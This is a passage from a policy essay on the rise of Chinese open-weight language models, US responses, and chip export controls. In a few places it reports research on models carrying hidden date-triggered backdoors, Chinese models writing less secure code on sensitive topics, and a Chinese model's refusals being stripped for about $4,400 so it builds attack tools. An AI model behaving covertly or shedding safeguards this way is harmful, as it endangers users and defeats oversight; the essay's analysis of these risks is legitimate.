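*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, by counting downloads and derivatives, which are new models adapted from existing ones. OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models, provides a third measure, the number of tokens each model processes.

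| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Hugging Face downloads | 97 million | 177 million | March 2025 |
| Total Hugging Face downloads | 1.15 billion | 723 million | March 2026 |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | 70% | about 26% | February 2026 |
| OpenRouter tokens, top 20 models | 75% | 25% | Week to 1 November 2026 |

Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025, mainly because of Qwen rather than DeepSeek. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads and 69% of all new derivatives. Qwen's rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads, but few people adapt models of that size.

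Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download. Automated software tests and bots therefore inflate the totals, especially for small models, and models under 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all downloads. The totals can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts as one download, and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, are excluded. The derivative figures depend on uploaders naming the model they started from, and they count a student's exercise the same as a commercial product. Lambert also runs the campaign that the figures support. However, he and Brand publish their list of models and acknowledge most of these problems.

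OpenRouter's data come closer to measuring actual use. In October 2026 the three most-used models on the service were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that DeepSeek held the top two places in the week to 25 October. By the following week, the October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash alone was handling about a quarter of the service's tokens.

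The national shares in the table come from DoNews' *周Token消耗榜*, a weekly Chinese report on token use, and cover only the 20 most-used models. These handled 155 trillion of the 194 trillion tokens that week. The 11 Chinese models among them handled 60% of all tokens. The total Chinese share could be as high as 80% if every model outside the top 20 was Chinese too, which is unlikely. In the week to 22 November, the Chinese models in the top nine handled 53% of all tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

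OpenRouter's users are also not typical of everyone who uses AI. Its *LLM Rankings* count only requests sent through its service, which leaves out ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or Google, and everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, nevertheless treated OpenRouter's total as the number of tokens that AI models processed worldwide. People who use a marketplace can compare prices easily, which favours cheap models. Cheap models may also use more tokens, because developers can afford to let them work through long tasks. The rankings combine open and closed models, so a country's share of tokens is not the same as its share of open-model use.

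The evidence supports the argument's premise that developers build on models they can download, and that more of them now choose Chinese ones. But it does not establish that Chinese models dominate AI use overall.

### Do tools and habits follow?

The evidence that users quickly form habits around a model is weaker. Such users would be slow to leave, but OpenRouter's users switch often. Among open models on the service, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% the following January, while Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, rose from zero to 27% within about a month of releasing a new model. In autumn 2026, when MiniMax, another Chinese developer, ended a free trial of M3.1 Flash, the model's weekly tokens fell by 55%. OpenRouter's users seem to choose models mainly on price.

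People who adapt models switch less often than people who only use them. Meta's and Google's models each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives through early 2026, although the two companies had released few models in the previous year. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026. Someone who only sends requests to a model can often switch by changing a line of code, but someone who has fine-tuned it, written tests for it and learned its quirks has a reason to keep it.

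New American models have also found users when companies released them. Lambert and Brand compare models by dividing each one's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 on this measure six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored about 11 after two months. DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1. V3.2 was compared with a class of larger models, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they are evidence against the idea that developers had become locked into Chinese models. They also weaken the claim that America had little time left to catch up.

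The link from models to hardware is even weaker. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, and companies that download them can run them on Nvidia chips too. A popular Chinese model could help Chinese chipmakers if its developer designed it for their products, but neither downloads nor token counts would show whether this was happening.

### Can a downloaded model create dependence?

Advocates said open models would give users independence, but also that they would give the government influence over those users. These claims are in tension, because a company that has downloaded R1 controls its copy. DeepSeek cannot switch it off, raise its price or see what the company does with it. The White House cited this independence in favour of open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, noting that start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. The op-ed in The Hill, however,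 had recommended open models as a way to make the world depend on American industry.

Open-source advocates argue that users need more than the copy of a model they already have. Models go out of date within months, so a company will want the next version, and the developer decides whether to publish it and on what terms. Llama's licence was restrictive enough that some users needed legal advice, as the ATOM Project notes, while Chinese developers chose simpler terms, which they could change for later models. The company will also have built up fine-tuned versions, software and staff experience that suit one family of models, so staying with that family is easier than switching. When DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026, it kept the same access point, so developers who used its service could move to the new version without changing their code.

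Users who control a model still may not know what they are running. In his congressional testimony, Fist cited Anthropic research in which a model behaved normally until a chosen trigger, such as a date, changed its behaviour. An agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) built on such a model could become a security risk inside an American company, even on the company's own servers. The experiment showed that a developer could build such a model, but it was not evidence that DeepSeek had done so.

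This reply works for companies that customise models heavily and expect to keep upgrading them. It is much weaker for a company that is happy with an old version or only rents access. In either case, the developer has much less control than a closed provider. If the United States wants that kind of control over other countries, it will get it more from chips and data centres than from weights. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) read the plan this way, arguing that American officials assumed allies would still struggle to deploy AI even with powerful open models, and would have to buy the whole package of hardware, models and software from the United States or China.

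### Influence and revenue

Advocates usually mean two things by influence. The first is technical influence, where the leading supplier benefits because other people's research and products fit its designs. The second is cultural influence. a16z argues that whoever supplies the basic models can shape the norms built into AI. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz made the point more strongly in a16z's *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), describing weights as encoded values that affect how devices will interpret subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Thierer compared AI with Hollywood, which spread American values abroad, and pointed out that DeepSeek had built censorship into R1. The concern is reasonable, since most users keep a model's default behaviour. But users who can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards can also remove its censorship, which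 they cannot do with a closed model.

The revenue claim looks weak so far. Downloads are free, and Yicai Global reported in November 2026 that monetization remained weak even as Chinese models led OpenRouter for a thirtieth week. The updated V4.1-Flash processed 48 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 1 November. At the off-peak prices DeepSeek set when it launched V4.1-Flash, that usage would cost roughly $7 million if every token was input and $29 million if every token was output. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because agents read far more than they write, and text the model has already processed is often cheaper. DeepSeek would not necessarily receive all the money, because other companies can host the model too. A supplier might earn more later from related services.

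### Who should build the American models?

People who accepted the argument disagreed about what the government should do. Thierer wanted it not to interfere. He dismissed industrial policy as costly and badly targeted, and wrote that America would not beat China by copying it. The ATOM Project wanted large, concentrated investment. In his launch essay on Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Lambert asked for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips to train open models. The campaign now asks for several such laboratories on its page, and says that spreading the same money over many small projects would fail because none would have enough chips to train a leading model.

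Its signatories include Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the non-profit laboratory Ai2; and Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI. Some run organisations that would benefit from such an investment.

Ten thousand chips is about five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Lambert estimated the cost of access at $100 million or more, according to a newspaper report quoted by Slashdot. That figure is very much a minimum, since renting 10,000 chips for a year at the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts would cost about $175 million, before paying any staff. American companies spend far more on closed models, but they earn revenue from subscriptions and usage. An open model's developer gives its main product away, so it was unclear who would pay.

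### What the AI Action Plan gave them

The competitiveness argument reached federal policy on 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The section repeats some of the older arguments, that open models help start-ups, academic researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. It adds the newer argument that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so America needs leading ones "founded on American values". The plan leaves developers free to decide whether to release a model openly.

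The White House plan's support for open models was a clear change from the official position in 2024, when NTIA recommended gathering evidence and keeping the option of restrictions. In Interconnects' *The White House's Plan for Open Models*, Lambert described the NTIA report as positive about open models but limited in its power to set an agenda. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the new support surprised some observers because members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The ATOM Project launched 12 days after the plan, so it cannot be credited with the change.

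The section's five recommendations were modest:

- develop financial markets for computing power, so that start-ups and academics do not have to sign long contracts with big cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation;
- prepare a lasting organisation to run that programme;
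- publish a new national plan for AI research;
- have NTIA bring companies and officials together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

The plan's section on open models sets no budget, number of chips or deadline, and it requires no agency to train or fund an open model. The programme for researchers comes closest to providing compute, but it relies on private companies for much of it. Advocates had won official support for their argument, and NTIA, which had studied whether to restrict open models, now had the job of promoting them. The ATOM Project called the plan an inflection point but said there was still a long way to go.

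Nvidia announced that it and the National Science Foundation were supporting an Ai2 project to build fully open models for scientists, and that the support included new hardware. This support went to one laboratory, while the ATOM Project wanted several with 10,000 chips each. On 20 November 2026, 16 months after the plan, two senior House Republicans were still asking President Trump to give American open-weight companies access to federal computing resources.

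### What the argument leaves undefended

The older arguments for openness apply to any model, since a small company can avoid depending on OpenAI by downloading a model from either California or Hangzhou. The competitiveness argument supports only American models, because its proponents count each download of a Chinese model as a loss to the United States, even when a company runs R1 on its own servers.

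The ATOM Project's page lists fears of hidden backdoors, insecure code and censorship in Chinese models, and compares their low prices with China's past dumping of subsidised exports. These reasons to build American alternatives would equally support discouraging or banning Chinese models. Thierer opposed a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to ban AI imports from and exports to China, mainly because it would slow American progress and push other countries towards Chinese technology. This argument defends American companies' reach but offers little support to an American who simply prefers a Chinese model.

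By November 2026, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, to discourage reliance on them. An advocate who had spent two years warning about that reliance would find it awkward to object. When people proposed restricting open models themselves in the summer of 2026, some advocates returned to their earlier arguments. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of that July, still appealed to American leadership. But in *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Horowitz defended open models as a source of security, innovation and competition, and warned of a market run by a handful of laboratories.

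## How China hawks divided over open models

Before R1, China hawks had a reason to restrict American open models, because Chinese developers could download them. R1 gave them a second concern, because Americans could now download a Chinese model about as good as American ones. A hawk could respond by trying to keep Chinese models out of the United States, or by helping American developers publish models good enough that few people would want the Chinese ones.

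A ban on Chinese models takes a cheap tool away from American companies while their foreign competitors keep it, and Washington cannot ban a model in Brazil or Indonesia. American open models could win users in those countries, but the Chinese government can download them too. Some hawks eventually proposed both restricting Chinese models at home and paying for American open ones. In the first weeks after R1's release, though, two Republican senators reacted in nearly opposite ways.

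### Cornyn's "good news" and Hawley's ban

John Cornyn, who had repeated the suggestion that China might be lying about DeepSeek, also called the open release "good news" because American companies could build on the technology if it was genuine. Bloomberg Government reported his comments on 29 January 2025, along with those of Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who was more worried. Warner wanted to consider how to stop China from getting America's most advanced models, but he conceded that what was already out could not be taken back.

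President Trump's response was closer to Cornyn's. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, Trump said no and called it "a very good development", saying AI would cost much less than people had expected. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that is sceptical of security-based trade restrictions, quoted the exchange approvingly and contrasted it with a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri.

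Hawley's bill was called the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned importing AI technology from China and exporting it there, restricted joint research with Chinese organisations, and prohibited investment in certain Chinese companies connected with AI.

The Internet Governance Project objected that Hawley's bill threatened the open-source software on which AI systems depend. An American who downloaded R1 could be importing Chinese AI technology, and one who posted a model on a public website could be exporting it, because people in China could download it. The ACLU and its allies had raised the same concern about exports in response to the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that would have given the president the power to control exports of AI models. Hawley's bill would have gone further by imposing a ban itself. It could have blocked Chinese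 models and also made it harder for Americans to publish competing ones.

Hawley's ban did not become law. In 2026, three American companies described to House investigators how they used Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article based on roughly the first 20 pages of the investigators' 50-page report, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three had broken a law.

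### Bans on government devices

Narrower restrictions had more success. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, New York and Virginia did the same within two weeks, and other states followed. Australia banned it from federal government devices in early February. That month, House members from both parties introduced a bill to remove it from US federal devices, and in December 2025 the annual defence law required the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems. In November 2026, two House committee chairmen recommended going further by barring all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work.

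These bans were easy to support because they dealt with a simple risk. An official who types a confidential memo into DeepSeek's app sends it to the company's servers, and a ban on the app prevents that. But an app ban does not restrict the model's weights, so a company in Texas could still download R1, run it in an American data centre and sell a service built on it to anyone not covered by a ban.

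### The April 2025 report on DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. Its chairman was John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and its senior Democrat was Raja Krishnamoorthi. The committee made four main claims:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company;
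- DeepSeek covertly changes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires;
- DeepSeek very probably used unlawful distillation of leading American models to build its own;
- DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that US rules now bar from export to China.

The claim about data, which involved the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile, was serious for people who used DeepSeek's app or website, but it did not apply to companies running the weights on their own servers. The claim about propaganda applies to the weights too, unless someone retrains them. The committee reported that the chatbot altered or suppressed more than 85% of its answers on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. That is good evidence of censorship on those subjects, but little evidence of how the model handles unrelated tasks such as working with spreadsheets.

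The distillation claim rested partly on information from OpenAI, which had reason to resent a cheaper competitor. The committee called distillation "highly likely", while OpenAI had publicly suggested in January only that DeepSeek might have done it. Calling distillation unlawful was also questionable without a court ruling, since breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime.

The committee recommended expanding chip export controls and enforcing them better, addressing the risks from Chinese models, and preparing for a strategic surprise in AI. Neither of its two main recommendations was about helping Americans publish their own open models.

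### Moolenaar's next investigation

Moolenaar was a sponsor of the ENFORCE Act in 2024, and soon after R1's release he and Krishnamoorthi asked the White House to consider further limits on the chips DeepSeek used. A year to the day after the DeepSeek report, he chaired a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, discussed more than theft. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use, and were working on everything from chips to finished applications, rather than aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. If Chan is right, the United States could keep its lead in the most advanced AI and still lose much of what Beijing is competing for.

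In the same month, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, chaired by the New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, began a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the food delivery company DoorDash. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that the letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by Andy Fang, one of the company's founders. Chinese experts told the newspaper that the request was political and that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their claim about costs is hard to dismiss, because the committees themselves found that low cost was one of the main reasons companies chose Chinese models.

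The chairmen published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026, hours after Trump returned from a notably friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. They drew on company documents, internal evaluations, classified briefings, and closed meetings with federal agencies, AI developers and academics. The House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), said the investigation had also examined whether American open-weight strategy left companies with a bad choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. That question had not been central to the committee's work on DeepSeek.

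### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how many companies use these models.

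DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models made by six or more Chinese companies. It had used 25 families of Chinese models in applications that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. That threshold is too low to show heavy dependence, since 25 uses at the minimum would total only $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

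The chairmen had a stronger case with Anysphere. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model it sells inside Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A company that had banned its programmers from using Chinese AI could have paid for it without knowing, because the product carried an American company's name.

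The committees described these three companies as examples. The examples show that some large American companies use Chinese models in daily business, but three cases chosen by investigators cannot establish how common this is.

### The five findings

The committees reached five main findings:

1. American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models.
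2. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to frontier performance. The United States has no competitive open alternative at the same price. In the independent ranking that the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms also sell Chinese laboratories data for training.
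4. Beijing deliberately uses open weights, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and developers have begun charging for what they used to give away.
5. The risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of the ways these models behave differently.

The committees had better evidence of extraction than in 2025. They cited a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's knowledge. The developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. The committees also cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a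 year from sales to Chinese laboratories. Those sales are ordinary business, so stopping them would mean restricting American companies.

As evidence of Beijing's intentions, the chairmen quoted an order from China's State Council, or cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The order is official policy, though most governments would like their technology to have influence abroad. The chairmen also quoted researchers at a state academy, who do not set policy but were more explicit about dependence, describing a combination of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

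In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen also pointed to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would hurt companies that expected to keep upgrading to newer models. They could also mean that officials in Beijing share American hawks' 2024 worry that publishing a model gives too much to a rival.

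Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, such as Tibet. A routine test of coding ability would probably miss this, since few testers would mention such topics in a coding request. A developer could cause the flaw by accident while training a model to avoid politics, but the buyer gets insecure code whether or not the flaw was intended.

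The committees' most alarming evidence was about hacking. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, Zhipu's model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, but someone could reduce that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

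The chairmen cited South Korea as a warning. Attackers broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack is good evidence that capable open models help criminals, but it does little to support keeping Chinese models out of American companies, because the attackers chose the model and didn't need the banks to be using it. The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. An army can use any published model, so the tenders are better evidence of the Chinese military's plans than of the risk to Airbnb.

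### What the chairmen recommended

The chairmen made 12 recommendations under five headings, the first of which was "Build the American Alternative". They wanted a national effort to develop American open-weight models. The Jerusalem Post reported that they asked the administration to give developers of these models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, partly to increase private buyers' confidence in them.

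The argument for federal computing power followed from the committees' belief that Chinese developers could sustain heavy losses because they had support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. An American company that gives its model away has no such backing and struggles to match their prices. Some American options already existed, including Nemotron from Nvidia, Muse Glimmer from Meta and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, but the chairmen considered them uncompetitive at the price businesses wanted.

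The chairmen also wanted to stop federal agencies, and contractors doing work for them, from using models developed in China, with waivers only in limited cases. Operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water would have to keep these models out of their riskiest functions. They wanted the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. If Anysphere had supplied such a list with Cursor, its customers would have known about Moonshot's model from the start.

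Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quoted Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expected companies to ignore security to save on upfront costs. If he is right, warnings will have little effect while Chinese models remain cheaper, and the government will have to either restrict them or help a competitor undercut them. The chairmen proposed some of each, but their restrictions mostly covered government work and critical infrastructure, so Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer guests.

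In April 2025 the main answer to DeepSeek from Moolenaar's committee was stronger controls. By November 2026 he also wanted Americans to publish more open weights and asked for public help in producing them, while still trying to keep chips and American capabilities away from Chinese developers. This was not quite a reversal. The 2024 bill could have restricted American open weights, but its supporters had insisted that it would not affect open models.

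### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a House bill written by Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, combined promotion of American open models with warnings and included no ban. It would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of these models, partly by identifying what prevents their adoption and working with American companies. The bill passed its subcommittee on 1 September and would go to the full committee, according to his office's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

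The bill would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) called this a double standard. The criticism is fair for risks that come from openness itself, even though the newspaper was defending Chinese companies. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an American open model too, and a company choosing between two models would want to know the risks of both. Other risks, such as censorship to satisfy Chinese law, are specific to Chinese models.

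The bill's prospects were uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Evans's bill still had to clear the full committee.

### Are Chinese models like Huawei equipment?

The chairmen opened their report by comparing Chinese models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen saw the same pattern in cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI.

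The comparison with Huawei is fair as an account of how the technology spreads. Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese models for much the same reasons that rural phone companies bought Huawei equipment, and no single company has much reason to consider how the country would be affected if they all did the same. Models may also be harder to find than labeled equipment on a phone mast, because a developer can download a model, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product.

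The comparison is weaker for surveillance. Network equipment carries other people's calls and data, and its maker usually supplies software updates while it is in use. Alibaba has no such continuing role in the copies of Qwen that Airbnb runs on American servers. The committees accepted that hosting models on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China.

Hosting a model locally does not rule out a hidden trigger in the model itself, the danger Fist had raised with Congress. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, warned that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. A router is easier to check because engineers can examine its software. The committees' evidence of insecure code is relevant, but it falls well short of showing that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor.

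Open models also create a different kind of dependence than Huawei equipment does. A phone company with Huawei equipment needs spare parts and updates, which sanctions or a decision in Beijing could cut off. A company with a downloaded model risks losing only the later versions. It can also usually replace the model more easily, as DoorDash's estimates suggest, because it doesn't have to change equipment on masts.

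The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, separated two risks that the Huawei comparison treats as one. The Chinese state could use AI systems directly against the United States, or Chinese systems could spread so widely that they create dependence and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Earlier warnings about Huawei were mostly about the first risk. The argument from the second is easier to defend for an open-weight model on an American server. It supports evaluating models, recording their origins and keeping alternatives available, but it is a weaker argument for a general ban.

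### Which belief changed

Many hawks stopped assuming that open weights mainly help China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more open models in America was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The next month, the conservative Manhattan Institute proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights, meaning protection from liability under set conditions, in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). The institute described Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI.

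The old case for keeping American models closed depended on America having the models that others wanted to copy. An open American model helps Chinese developers less if they already have a better one. Bessent also said that Chinese firms were distilling America's closed models, which weakened the case for secrecy, because competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, even without its weights. And if Americans did not publish open models, businesses could use Chinese ones instead.

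Hawks who supported American open models did not want developers to publish everything. The chairmen treated Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a reason for alarm once a Chinese open model had matched it, and an American open model with the same ability would be just as easy to misuse. Their support makes most sense for models that are good enough for businesses to use but less capable than the most dangerous closed ones. That limit will be hard to maintain because they also complained that American open models were not good enough.

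China hawks continued to see Chinese technology as a threat. In a July Washington Examiner article, *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, Raleigh (2026) warned that cheap Chinese models would bring dependency, censorship and political leverage. But hawks disagreed about how to respond. In August, CNAS (2026) argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It called for better evidence about the models and direct action to weaken their developers.

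In January 2025, Cornyn welcomed the chance for American companies to build on an open Chinese model. Anysphere later built on Moonshot's, and the chairmen, who were warier than Cornyn, cited this in their report as a warning.

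## Whether DeepSeek showed that chip export controls fail

In 2024, China hawks and many safety advocates wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. R1 made this policy look doubtful, because a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model after more than two years of export controls.

The export controls clearly did not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a model like R1. Their supporters have mostly defended them by arguing that the controls left China further behind than it would otherwise have been, which is harder to judge.

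### The case that the controls failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared nine days after R1 and clearly states the case against the controls. It argued that rules meant to slow China might be speeding it up, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power. It also argued that broad controls cost American companies sales abroad while doing little for American leadership in AI.

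DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some support to the efficiency argument in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek designed its own model structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama's. Liang said the company wanted to get stronger models out of limited resources.

But Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to model structure and training methods and the other to less efficient use of data. If scarcity reliably made engineers efficient, Chinese laboratories as a group should have been doing better by then, 21 months after the first controls. DeepSeek's efficiency looks more like the work of one unusually good laboratory.

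The lost sales are a real cost of the policy, but a hawk would gladly accept them if the controls kept China well behind.

### The case that they came too late

The October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling H100s to China but not H800s, which it made for Chinese customers. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House Science Committee that, according to former officials, the government knew by December 2022 that sales of the H800 and the similar A800 would defeat the purpose of the controls. The government did not block those sales until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes other products.

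DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800 chips that it had probably received before the United States banned their sale to China. V3 is therefore good evidence that the original export rules had a large loophole. It is much weaker evidence that the rules in force during its training failed, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years.

This defence is reasonable, but if supporters can attribute every strong Chinese model to chips that arrived before the latest rule, nothing could count as evidence against the controls. In early February, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) took a more practical line and argued for smarter controls.

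The best-known evidence that the controls hurt is Liang's complaint in the 2024 interview that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He apparently still thought so in July 2026. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on minutes of an investor meeting that month at which Liang attributed every difference from American companies, including in talent, to computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are authentic. Liang was also speaking to people who had just invested in the company, and blaming a lack of chips would worry them less than blaming a lack of ability.

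According to the minutes, the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced Chinese ones. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, and Liang said it could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent the whole sum on compute.

### Amodei's argument

Two weeks before R1's release, Dario Amodei called for tighter chip controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger. In late January, he responded to people who thought DeepSeek had proved him wrong. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted DeepSeek's account of how it had trained its models and argued that the controls now mattered even more.

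He began with scaling, the tendency of models to improve fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. An idea that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. Companies put the savings into training a better model instead of buying fewer chips, because a better model is worth so much. If everyone becomes twice as efficient, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival keeps its tenfold advantage.

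Amodei thought R1 owed much to its timing. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was a new stage of training, and developers were still spending little on it, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. Any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply, but only until its richest competitors began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the same stage. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training cost $294,000, which fits his account.

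V3 impressed him more. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older", for a good deal less money.

### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei claimed that V3's cost was about what the industry trend predicted, and readers can test this with his own numbers. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer should be able to reproduce a model after *m* months for 1/4^(*m*/12) of its original cost. The cost would fall by a factor of 2.2 after seven months and 3.2 after ten. He said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so the table uses three possible figures.

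| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cost to match it 7 to 10 months later | Half that cost, if V3 was worse |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $6.3–8.9 million | $3.1–4.5 million |
| $30 million | $9.4–13.4 million | $4.7–6.7 million |
| $50 million | $15.7–22.3 million | $7.9–11.1 million |

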